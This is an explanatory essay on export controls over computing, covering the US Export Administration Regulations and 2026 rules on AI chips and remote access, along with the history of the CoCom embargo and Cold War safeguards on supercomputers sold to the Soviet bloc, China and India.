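# Export controls on computing from the Cold War to the AI age: machines, chipmaking equipment and remote access

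## How a government controls computing beyond its borders

Export controls are rules that require a government licence before an item goes abroad or changes hands there. Many cover weapons, and others cover dual-use items, which are products, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Computers are dual-use because the same machine can forecast the weather and help design a warhead. Since 1949 the United States and its allies have used export controls to limit the computing power that rival states can obtain, first the Soviet Union and its partners, and more recently mainly China.

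Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, writes that export controls most often aim to stop particular foreign states, organisations or people from acquiring particular goods and the know-how to design and make them. The Export Control Act of 1949 first gave the President lasting peacetime powers to do this, when the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier in some sectors. As other countries rebuilt their industries, buyers whom the United States refused could increasingly find other suppliers. The Export Administration Act of 1979 therefore directed the President to negotiate with the governments in CoCom, the informal Western committee that coordinated the embargo on communist states until 1994. CoCom's looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves licensing decisions to each member.

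The main legal authority today is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike the earlier acts, has no expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, uses this authority to write and enforce the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for dual-use items.

### Export, reexport and transfer

The EAR cover nearly everything inside the United States and nearly every American-made item anywhere else, except published information and the results of open research. This coverage gives the government jurisdiction over an item, but most trade under the EAR needs no license application. BIS says a "relatively small percentage" of exports require one.

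The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three events that may require a licence. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. Suppose an American firm ships a server to a dealer in Singapore, who sells it to a university in Vietnam. The university later gives it to a shipyard in the same city. The shipment to Singapore is an export, the shipment to Vietnam is a reexport, and the handover to the shipyard is an in-country transfer. Each may need its own licence. BIS treats a shipment routed through a third country as an export to its final destination.

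If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, the EAR treat this as an export to the employee's country, even though the information stays in the United States. This is called a "deemed export". However, the main licence requirements for AI chips and chipmaking equipment do not cover deemed exports, according to the June 2026 text of *Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

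### A licence decision in order

Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell AI servers to a hosting company in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* sets out the facts the manufacturer must establish, roughly in the following order.

The manufacturer first identifies the item by looking for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description, often with a performance threshold. Exporters classify their own goods and are responsible for mistakes, though they can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a ruling. Items not on the list fall into a residual class called EAR99.

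The exporter then checks the destination. For most listed items it uses the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons for control in which an X means that the sale needs a licence. For AI chips, the regulations name the destinations directly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026, citing the risk of diversion (delivery to someone other than the authorised buyer). Sales to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. The invented hosting company is Malaysian, so the manufacturer needs a licence.

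Even if the item and the country had raised no difficulty, the manufacturer would still have to ask who will receive the servers and what they will do with them. These questions apply to every item under the EAR, including EAR99 goods, which are not on the control list. The buyer may be on a government blacklist, or the purpose may be one that BIS restricts everywhere, such as work on missiles or chemical weapons. Restrictions on purpose, called end-use controls, generally depend on what the exporter knows. For example, BIS's end-use controls on supercomputers and advanced chipmaking require a licence when the exporter has "knowledge" at the time of shipment that the item is headed for the restricted use.

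If the answers indicate that a licence is required, the exporter checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for some class of transaction. If none covers the transaction, the exporter applies for a licence, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason against it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why the licence should be granted, and under a policy of denial, an application has little chance of success.

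A government can transform an export control by changing only how it reviews licence applications. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain AI chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a licence, but applicants had a better chance of getting one. Review policy can also depend on quantity. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a January 2025 rule, since rescinded, under which BIS would have presumed approval until a country had received its allocation of chips, and denial after that.

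### The Entity List

The Entity List is the blacklist that matters most for computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published it in February 1997, according to its *Entity List* page, to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments decides which organisations to add or remove. For each entry, BIS specifies which items need a licence and how it will review applications. Licence exceptions are almost never available.

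Suppose Northgate, a fictional computer maker, buys American keyboards that don't require a licence. The committee then lists Northgate for all items under the EAR. From that day, the keyboard supplier needs a licence to sell to Northgate, and so does a dealer in a third country who stocks American keyboards.

A listing applies only to the company it names, so a listed company can get around it by setting up another company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried two remedies. It can list an address, for instance when several listed firms share one. In September 2025 it also issued a rule extending the restrictions to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed entities. BIS suspended that rule in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. While the rule is suspended,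 a separately incorporated subsidiary of Northgate can continue to buy keyboards unless BIS lists it too.

### Goods made in other countries

Much of the world's computing hardware comes from factories outside the United States. American law reaches it through two rules that work quite differently.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few countries under the tightest restrictions, such as Iran. The firm selling the product has to calculate this share itself. For example, if a Swedish hospital scanner worth $100,000 contains $20,000 of controlled American electronics, the Swedish firm can sell it to Egypt without regard to the EAR, but a sale to Iran would fall under them.

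For some goods BIS has set the threshold at zero, so any controlled American component brings them under American rules. This applies to fast computers with American processors going to certain countries, and to some lithography equipment, which prints the patterns on chips, going to factories that make the most advanced ones. The zero threshold for that equipment lapses if the country that first exported the machine also controls it. Japan put such equipment on its own control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, which suggests that the rule gives allies a reason to adopt their own controls.

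The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts, because coverage depends on how the product was made. For example, a designer in one country might order a chip from a factory in another that tests its chips on a machine built with American technology. BIS regards equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, as a "major component" of the plant. If the technology used to build the tester is of a specified kind and the chip is on the relevant list, the chip falls under the EAR even if neither firm has ever dealt with an American customer.

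Each version of the rule pairs a list of products with a list of destinations, buyers or uses. In April 2026 the rule had eleven versions, including one for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world and one for items bound for a supercomputer in China. The version for chipmaking equipment can even cover a foreign machine because of a single chip inside it, if the plant that made the chip relied on American technology.

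Allies have resented this reach for decades. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (2023), an essay by the historians John Krige and Mario Daniels for *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes a 1984 memo in which the British computer maker ICL complained of "technological imperialism". ICL suspected that Washington was invoking security to preserve American firms' lead over their Western competitors. Krige and Daniels also point out that a control works only if all the producers of a technology comply with it. The United States can seek that compliance by extending its law to foreign factories or by negotiating, but each approach can interfere with the other.

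### From chipmaking equipment to data centre

Computing power is the product of a chain of industries, which for present purposes has five steps.

1. Equipment makers build the machines that print, etch, deposit and inspect the microscopic layers of a chip.
2. A factory runs hundreds of these machines in sequence to turn silicon wafers into chips.
3. The finished processor goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy.
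4. A server maker mounts several processors in one computer, with power supplies, cooling and network links.
5. A data centre connects the servers, often thousands of them, and its operator uses the computing power or rents it out.

American regulations control each step separately. They list certain chipmaking equipment, HBM, AI chips and the computers that contain them as distinct items. They also restrict equipment for plants in China that make advanced chips, and since November 2026 they have applied to data centres based on the customers those data centres serve. A government can therefore limit a rival's computing by controlling the machines, the means of making them, or their use. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered all three: AI chips and computers, chipmaking items, and goods destined for Chinese supercomputers.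 The three approaches require officials to know very different things.

To control finished machines or chips, officials need a performance threshold that separates the products that worry them from ordinary ones. In the 1990s they counted millions of theoretical operations per second; since 2023 they have used total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's speed. The exporter can read the figure off a specification sheet and officials can check it, but they have to keep raising the threshold as ordinary products get faster. Control is harder after delivery, because the buyer may resell the machine. BIS may inspect goods abroad, but only with due regard for the host government's jurisdiction. It keeps some control over equipment that needs renewable software keys, because a key requires the same permission as the hardware it unlocks. If BIS lists the buyer after the sale, the next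 key needs a licence.

Controlling chipmaking equipment can have a larger effect than controlling the chips themselves, since refusing one machine prevents all the chips it would have made. It also requires more judgement, because officials have to work out which tools a rival cannot build or buy elsewhere, which factories produce advanced chips and which only simple ones, and whether foreign suppliers will step in. The results take years to appear. Know-how matters as much as equipment, because much of the knowledge a factory needs is held by its engineers. Krige and Daniels trace American attempts to control such knowledge back to the 1940s.

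Controlling how a computer is used means finding out who is running work on it, perhaps from another continent. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, noted in 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had historically not broadly regulated remote access alone. None of the three events in the EAR clearly describes remote access, since the machine stays where it is. When BIS relaxed its review policy for chips to China in January 2026, it required applicants to list remote end users who were located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company was based there. The rule of November 2026 goes further and is meant to stop buyers from getting around the limits on shipments by renting computers in third countries, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

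As Morrison Foerster explain, the new rule still starts from the shipment of chips. It requires a licence when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. To apply the rule, someone must keep track of who the data centre's customers are, who ultimately owns them and how much capacity they rent. For example, a data centre in Norway that serves only local banks in March may take on a large Chinese tenant in June. Its operator then needs a licence for chips that lawfully entered the country without one.

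## CoCom and the embargo on computers, 1949 to 1994

CoCom, the Western embargo committee, grew out of secret talks that ended in November 1949. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. Canada and West Germany joined within months and Japan in 1953, and by 1989 there were seventeen members. No treaty bound them. The Office of Technology Assessment (1979), which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that even a written agreement had ever existed. It also reported a suggestion that publicity might have forced some governments to leave, because of opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws.

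American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but Washington never did so. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth more than the aid.

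### Lists and exceptions

CoCom members maintained separate lists for munitions, nuclear materials and dual-use industrial goods. Computers came under the industrial list, which had several levels of control. Members could sell embargoed goods only with everyone's consent. They could sell some other goods up to a set quantity, and others freely as long as they monitored the buyer's use and reported the sale. The lists were secret, but some members published national lists that were nearly identical. The American list marked the items that only the United States controlled, so anyone could work out the CoCom list by removing them.

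Suppose that in 1975 a French firm wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish steelworks. The French government would ask CoCom for an exception, a one-time permission. Representatives met every week in Paris to consider such requests, and all of them had to agree. The rules gave them 18 days, with extensions. In Washington, officials from five departments reviewed the request with advice from the CIA. If the officials disagreed, they could pass it up through two more levels, so the American answer was often late.

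If a member objected, France could still declare a national interest and sell anyway. Governments did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, they settled an awkward case privately or never submitted it. If the French firm sold the machine without permission, it could be punished only under French law.

The committee rarely refused a request for an exception. The Office of Technology Assessment counted 12 refusals among 1,380 cases in 1974 and 31 among 1,087 in 1977, and the United States had objected in 30 of those 31. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. From 1973 to 1977 computers made up between half and two-thirds of the total, excluding a few very large sales that fell through. About half of all requests came from the United States, even though it argued for the strictest embargo. The office attributed this to American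 firms being the preferred or only suppliers of many of the computers on the list. The low refusal rate probably understates the effect of the controls, since firms had little reason to apply when they expected a refusal.

### Computers under control

CoCom imposed controls on computers in 1958, according to Gong's *Computers for China* (2025). Computers had already done ballistic calculations and helped to develop the atomic bomb, and American delegates later argued that the machines could improve the yield of warheads and the accuracy of missiles. The controls came just as members were giving up much of the broader embargo of the Korean War years. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduces an estimate that the embargo list fell from 181 items in March 1958 to 118 in July.

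Members of the committee reviewed its lists every three or four years, but computers improved so quickly that goods that were rare at one review could be ordinary by the next. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history based on British government archives, quotes a complaint from the electronics industry that integrated circuits would still be on the list when they were "as common as lamps" if the committee kept making only minor adjustments. In 1967 the industry's trade body wanted to scrap the list.

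When members relaxed the limits, they usually raised the permitted speed. In March 1974 the Nixon administration raised the processing rate above which a computer needed a special licence, and in return strengthened the conditions on how buyers used their machines (Leese, 2023, *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*). In December 1975 Henry Kissinger, the Secretary of State, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that a computer performing ten million operations a second was too fast for either China or the Soviet Union.

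Some American officials thought that limits on computer speed addressed the wrong problem. In 1976 a Defense Department panel led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, argued that the greater danger was the spread of design and manufacturing know-how. The panel feared that the Soviets would gain enough experience running advanced computers to learn to build their own. European governments replied that they had no legal power to control know-how as distinct from equipment, and many of their officials did not think the two could be separated.

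After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even personal computers more tightly. CoCom members agreed in principle on new rules for computers, software and telephone switching equipment on 12 July 1984, according to the British parliamentary record (Hansard, *Computers Strategic Export Controls*, 1984). By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and members relaxed the rules sharply. The trade news service Tech Monitor reported that firms could now seek licences for systems processing up to 1,000 million bits a second. This limit covered both large IBM and ICL mainframes and personal computers built around Intel's 80486 chip. Members disbanded CoCom in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement followed two years later.

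### From stricter terms for China to easier ones

During the Korean War, CoCom members set up a separate committee for China, called ChinCom, with a longer list of banned goods than the one for the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the lists differed because the Soviet embargo was part of a long competition with another superpower, while the Chinese embargo was a punishment for China's role in Korea. Members dropped the extra restrictions, known as the "China differential", in 1957.

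In the late 1960s CoCom's members adopted a new differential, this time aimed at China's nuclear weapons programme. For 42 items, they simplified licensing for sales to the Soviet Union but not for sales to China. The American delegation wanted a stricter rule for computers, arguing in late 1968 that China should receive none that met CoCom's definition.

Richard Nixon's opening to China undid most of this. Members formally abolished ChinCom, which had long been inactive, in January 1972, and by March 1975 they had removed 41 of the 42 items from the differential, leaving only computers. Gong describes a Japanese firm that wanted Prime Minister Tanaka Kakuei to take computers to Beijing as gifts in September 1972. His government was keen but could not get CoCom's approval.

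Even an approved sale could take years. In 1974 a French oil firm and the French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer maker, agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 for oil exploration for $6.7 million. The US government did not consent until October 1976, while the parties argued over how to monitor the machine. The computer reached China only in September 1979.

By then American policy was turning in China's favour. In March 1980, three months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States proposed that CoCom treat China more generously than the Soviet Union, and the other members broadly agreed. Computers accounted for 22 per cent of American export licences for China in 1979 and 41 per cent in 1981. In May 1982 Washington and Tokyo agreed to let China buy the Hitachi M-180 and the comparable IBM 3033, although both, Gong writes, were sophisticated enough to help develop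 nuclear weapons.

### Quarrels among the allies

The agreement on the Hitachi and IBM machines took two years to negotiate. Japan and the United States had competed inside the committee over the Chinese market before. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve the sale of an IBM 370/138 to a Chinese factory. Japan argued that the application was its to make, because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled them. West Germany, which had had similar trouble with IBM, supported Japan. The dispute was over who should apply, not over security. The United States withdrew its application, Japan applied for the same computer, and CoCom approved it.

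Britain's complaints were more serious, because its computers contained American components and Washington could block their resale. ICL, formed in 1968 from nearly all the country's computer makers, hoped for orders of £50 million to £100 million from Eastern Europe over five years. Its chairman, John Wall, urged the British government to win American approval for the first machines without letting IBM learn how large the market was. In 1970 the United States vetoed the sale of two ICL computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. Nixon gave way after Prime Minister Edward Heath appealed to him personally, but in return Washington wanted British support for tight computer controls at the next review of the embargo list.

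Britain and the United States already had an understanding that Britain could sell all but the most powerful computers but would not sell the know-how to make them. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*, which summarises work by the historian Frank Cain, says the United States allowed the sale of slower British machines to keep Britain engaged in CoCom. *Swimming with the coelacanth* reports that France went ahead with a computer deal in Romania without CoCom's approval.

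In 1982 the United States imposed a re-export licence requirement on the computers that ICL sold from Britain, and ICL protested to the British government. The company's 1984 memo about "technological imperialism" was part of this dispute. In July 1984 the MP Paddy Ashdown complained that the Pentagon was briefing American firms on the confidential computer talks while British firms were told nothing (Hansard 1984).

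The British evidence that the United States used CoCom to help its own companies is mostly suspicion. The Office of Technology Assessment called similar charges from other allies possibly unfounded, and noted that Europeans increasingly blamed slow American procedures instead. American firms also lost business because of American controls. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass. He reversed the decision nine months later, but the contract eventually went to a French company.

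### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the VAX

The Soviet Union worked hard to evade the embargo. In 1963 the KGB, its intelligence service, created a directorate to acquire Western technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reports that by the early 1980s about a thousand officers worldwide were doing this work, including some sixty at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The officers set up dummy companies, bribed customs officials and placed agents inside Western firms. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western items in Soviet hands.

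Other machines came from willing sellers. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg sold the Soviets advanced computer-controlled milling machines in violation of CoCom's rules. The machines ended up in a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers. The suppliers shipped them directly, whereas smugglers usually routed goods through a third country. Galeev and Sastry write that the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models not on the control lists, and that the Norwegian trade ministry recorded them as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept adjusting the software at the Soviet sites until 1984.

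According to Lind and Mastanduno, the affair came to light in 1987, when American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had new, far more advanced propellers, which were quieter and made the submarines harder for NATO to track. An investigation led to the two companies, but the shipyard had already had the machines for several years. The United States imposed sanctions on the Norwegian supplier and restricted imports from Toshiba.

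Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet approaches but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

Galeev and Sastry consider Toshiba-Kongsberg the only evasion case to provoke a strong American policy response, which they attribute partly to American anxiety about Japanese competition. They contrast it with the 1983 diversion of a VAX, a computer made by the American firm Digital Equipment, and with a semiconductor smuggling operation that ran from 1977 to 1980. If they are right, the penalty for breaking the rules depended a good deal on who the seller was, and penalties applied that way are a poor deterrent to other sellers.

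### Did CoCom work?

Lind and Mastanduno, writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, draw three lessons from CoCom. Narrow controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and tempts suppliers to defect. A determined target still gets much of the technology. Controls also damage relations among the countries that impose them, even when those countries share an enemy and trade little with it, as CoCom's members did.

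The evidence that the controls expanded is mixed. CoCom's embargo list shrank from 285 items in January 1952 to 149 in March 1976. The American agenda grew, however, first with the Bucy panel's focus on know-how and then with the push to restrict personal computers. The number of items is also a poor measure of the controls' reach. As integrated circuits spread into ordinary products, an unchanged entry covered more and more civilian trade, so the controls could restrict business more even as the list got shorter.

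Their case is stronger on access to technology. Documents from a KGB defector led the Defense Department to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The official who ran the department's export control effort had earlier estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of two to five years. Neither estimate is very solid, and the department had a stake in both, since it used the later one to show that technology was getting past the controls and the earlier one to show that the controls mattered.

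Krige and Daniels's main example of damage to alliances is the dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration tried to force British, French and West German firms to break their contracts with the Soviets. European governments told the firms to carry on, and the administration eventually backed down. Krige and Daniels call the episode the low point in CoCom's history, but CoCom lasted another decade. The dispute was also over sanctions that the United States imposed unilaterally, so it is weaker evidence that controls agreed with allies are dangerous.

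Galeev and Sastry take a more favourable view of the embargo: "for all intents and purposes, it worked". They attribute what success it had to cooperation among the member countries. Their evidence suggests that the Soviet Union's poor use of what it obtained also contributed. Soviet archives show a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer. Ministries asked several intelligence agencies for identical machines and outbid one another. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* adds that the Soviet bloc and China had largely cut themselves off from Western trade, which made the embargo easier to enforce.

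Lind and Mastanduno accept that the Soviets used Western technology badly, but they blame central planning rather than CoCom. Factory managers had to meet quotas, and installing new technology put those quotas at risk. Managers at one chemical plant were so helpless that they made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

The effects of CoCom and of central planning are hard to separate, because the embargo and Soviet policy influenced each other. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a master's thesis in history, traces the damage back to 1967, when Soviet leaders decided to import and copy foreign computers at the expense of original research. This made Soviet computing depend on machines that CoCom could delay. A licence might take several years, foreign documentation took about eighteen months to reach Soviet scientists,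 and starting production could take another two years. Cappiello estimates that the capacity of Western machines doubled at least four times in that period, an increase of at least sixteenfold. On this account, the embargo did harm by delaying computers, and it could do so only because Soviet leaders had chosen to rely on imports.

It is uncertain how much more the Soviet Union would have achieved if it could have bought freely. Officials and business people in Europe and Japan told the Office of Technology Assessment that ending CoCom would have made little difference, since the Soviets had few goods to pay with and were difficult customers. Many of these officials and business people wanted fewer controls, so their view deserves somewhat less weight. Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, concluded that the embargo was "probably"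 an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it delayed their development. The evidence does not seem to support a stronger conclusion.

If the embargo worked mainly because the Soviet economy wasted the technology it acquired, a similar embargo should work less well against a country that uses technology efficiently. Lind and Mastanduno argue that China is such a country. Galeev and Sastry judge CoCom more favorably, but they also doubt that the same strategy would have the same results against China.

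## Supercomputers sold with rules on who could use them, 1968 to 2006

In the late 1960s Western firms began negotiating to sell the Soviet Union computers powerful enough to help with nuclear weapons work. Blocking the sales would have shut the firms out of a promising market, but approving them required trusting the buyer. The United States and its allies compromised by allowing some sales on conditions, which officials called "safeguards", that included supervising the machines on Soviet soil after delivery. The historian Mario Daniels reconstructs this system in his contribution to Bellotti, Daniels and Shin's *Einblicke / Insights* (2024).

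### Inspectors in Soviet computer rooms

The US Atomic Energy Commission drew up the first list of safeguards in November 1969, when the Soviets were looking for computers for the physics institute at Serpukhov. They were most interested in the American CDC 6600, which was up to 46 times faster than the largest Soviet machine, the BESM-6. The US government refused that sale, so the remaining option was the two ICL 1906A computers that Britain wanted to sell.

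After Edward Heath's appeal to Nixon reopened the ICL case, a panel of American experts estimated that the Soviets would have to divert about 25 per cent of the machine's capacity for two years or more to make cheating worthwhile. The panel thought that foreign scientists working at the institute would probably notice a diversion on that scale. Nixon approved the sale in May 1971 on condition that Britain enforced the safeguards. Heath told Parliament in July that the contract would confine the computers to peaceful purposes (Hansard, 1971), but he did not describe the conditions.

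The Nixon administration's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (March 1974) raised the limit for simplified approval of computer sales from 8 million to 32 million bits processed per second. Officials would review sales of faster machines one by one and approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications". The memorandum also ordered further study of which safeguards would be effective and affordable.

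According to Daniels, officials relied on five measures, though few sales involved all of them. Buyers had to let Western specialists visit the computer for a fixed period, sometimes ten years, and the largest machines required monthly visits. Buyers also had to keep detailed records of the machine's computations and give them to the local American embassy for intelligence analysts to study. If a computer seemed too powerful for its stated job, officials made the manufacturer scale it down. They also limited the spare parts on site, because large computers broke down often and would eventually stop working without replacements. In exceptional cases, the manufacturer's employees stayed with the machine for years.

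The Kama River truck factory and the airline Aeroflot both bought American computers on these terms. Resident engineers were to stay for three years, with access to the computer rooms at all times. The manufacturers had to inspect the machines every month indefinitely and report to the US government on how the Soviets used the computer time.

The Soviet Union wanted the computers badly enough to accept all this, even though it refused to admit international nuclear inspectors until 1986. In *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (JMC, 1985), the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy proposed using this demand to gain wider access, by selling the Soviets technology in return for the right to visit the places where they used it and the opening of more Soviet cities to foreigners.

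The manufacturers had to pay for the supervision and disliked both the cost and the role. IBM had qualms about asking its employees "to engage in surveillance". ICL spent between £60,000 and £80,000 a year on the Serpukhov safeguards. A West German delegate to CoCom calculated that five years of monthly visits would cost about 5 per cent of a typical system's price, and a British delegate said that ten years of quarterly visits would use up the entire profit. American officials thought both delegates were exaggerating.

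The Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy raised a more serious objection, that a company had little reason to report its own customer's violations. Control Data, the maker of the CDC 6600, told Congress in 1977 that the Soviets had never broken a safeguard agreement. The panel identified no violation in its report either. But if Bucy was right about the sellers' incentives, the lack of reported violations is weak evidence that the Soviets complied.

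### Diversions that inspectors could miss

In 1974 IBM wanted to sell a reservation system to Intourist, the Soviet state travel agency. A task force led by the Defense Department studied how the Soviets might misuse it, and Ellsworth (1975) passed its findings to the Secretary of Commerce in *Letter to Honorable Rogers C. B. Morton from Robert Ellsworth*. The system had two processors, one for live bookings and the other for reports and backup. Each could work as a separate computer, so the Soviets could run secret work on the backup processor during the day, and an outside observer would have very little chance of noticing.

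The task force looked for a way to make the hardware unsuitable for weapons work. It considered disabling floating-point arithmetic, which weapons designers need for calculations with very large and very small numbers. Every modification it examined was either too expensive for IBM or too easy for the Soviets to reverse. It did, however, recommend supplying 24 disk drives at first instead of 48.

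The KGB already received a daily list of arriving tourists, and with the new system it could follow foreigners' movements through their hotel and train bookings. No safeguard could prevent this. An inspector might find a missile program on a travel agency's computer, but this surveillance would use the same records and software as the agency's ordinary business.

Officials refused the licence in September 1975. A year later they approved a smaller system for Intourist, with a single IBM 370/145 processor. IBM's representatives were to stay for at least three years, and longer if Intourist was not yet using at least 75 per cent of the system for its stated purpose. That left up to a quarter for other uses, the same margin the Serpukhov panel had considered tolerable.

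By then American officials were becoming less tolerant of small diversions. In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service, which ran one of three world centres in a United Nations forecasting network. The Cyber 76 was more than sixteen times as powerful as the Kama computer. Control Data offered to station two employees in Moscow, who alone would hold the operating system's source code. The machine would halt if anyone tried to run it with invalid software, and staff in the United States would monitor it live over a communications line.

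A group of 26 government experts rejected the plan in June 1976. They argued that the Soviets could divert the machine in bursts of 100 milliseconds, too short to detect, that would add up to a militarily significant calculation. Control Data replied that getting even ten hours a month this way would take 12,000 jobs a day, which would be easy to see in the usage records. It also said that one nuclear task for the US government needed 450 hours on a Cyber 76. At ten hours a month, that would take almost four years.

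The company wanted the sale, but its arithmetic suggests that the 100-millisecond argument was a weak reason to refuse a weather computer. The experts' stronger argument was that no safeguard could guarantee detection. Officials had accepted some undetected use at Serpukhov, but five years later, with relations between the superpowers worsening, they would not. The Commerce Department refused the licence in June 1977. Sales of large computers to the Soviet Union dwindled and stopped by the end of the decade.

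### Soviet-bloc scientists and American universities

A scientist from a communist country could still travel to the West to use a computer there. In March 1984 a committee of American officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. Japan agreed that contracts for foreign sales would deny access to nationals of the countries under CoCom's embargo, including China. West Germany also joined the arrangement, which the governments kept secret.

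The United States had no such rule at home. The U.S. Department of State's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of secret papers that the CIA later released, shows officials trying to write one. Scientists from the embargoed countries had already spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, and some officials argued that this was enough time for significant military work. Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications to keep visitors from those countries away from its supercomputers. American negotiators had told the Japanese that the United States would act soon.

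Officials weighed three options for computers at universities and private companies:

- The government could ban access outright and enforce the ban by refusing visas or attaching conditions to them. This would match Japan's policy and spare universities the work of enforcement. It would also end some harmless joint research, and other countries might retaliate against American scientists.
- It could ban access but grant exceptions case by case. Universities would find this easier to accept, but officials would have to review every request.
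- It could allow indirect access for approved projects, with the managers of each computer centre screening the visitors' programs. Managers would probably resent the job, and remote users would make it harder. Officials also thought that the United States could not go on demanding a complete ban from foreign buyers if it chose this option.

Officials expected some academics to object that a ban would restrict scientific and academic freedom. The timing was awkward because the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, was about to pay for four new supercomputer centres at Princeton, Cornell, Illinois and San Diego. The centres were meant to give many more researchers access to fast machines.

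The committee met on 12 August 1985 under William Schneider, an under secretary of state. Most agencies wanted a strict ban on the government's own supercomputers. The Energy Department and the White House science office would not agree, saying nobody had briefed them on the threat. Schneider put off the decision. The committee also agreed to treat the NSF centres like private machines, so any ban on government computers would not automatically apply to them.

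Schneider agreed to consult the universities before imposing anything on them. A team led by the State Department would visit several campuses and present the complete ban as a starting point for discussion, and the committee would return to the matter in September. Meanwhile, the United States was still demanding that foreign buyers accept a restriction it had not imposed on its own universities.

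The NSF accepted most of the voluntary security guidelines that officials proposed for the centres, but it also objected that there were too many remote terminals to secure each one. It suggested instead protecting the smaller "front-end" computers through which users reached the supercomputer. The committee sent the question back to its working group.

### India's Cray and the Param

India wanted a supercomputer to study the monsoon and asked for a Cray XMP-24, an American machine with two processors. The US government considered that model too advanced to sell to a country with close ties to the Soviet Union. In October 1987 India settled for the single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The two governments signed one agreement on the sale and another with guidelines for future American computer exports to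 India.

The machine went to India's weather service. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, cites Indian press reports from May 1992 that aeronautical engineers had asked to use it for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The computer's operators turned them away. The refusal is unusually direct evidence that a restriction on use worked, though one publicised case cannot show how often other people got around the restriction. Cray, which wanted to sell India more machines, cited the reports as proof that its safeguards were sound.

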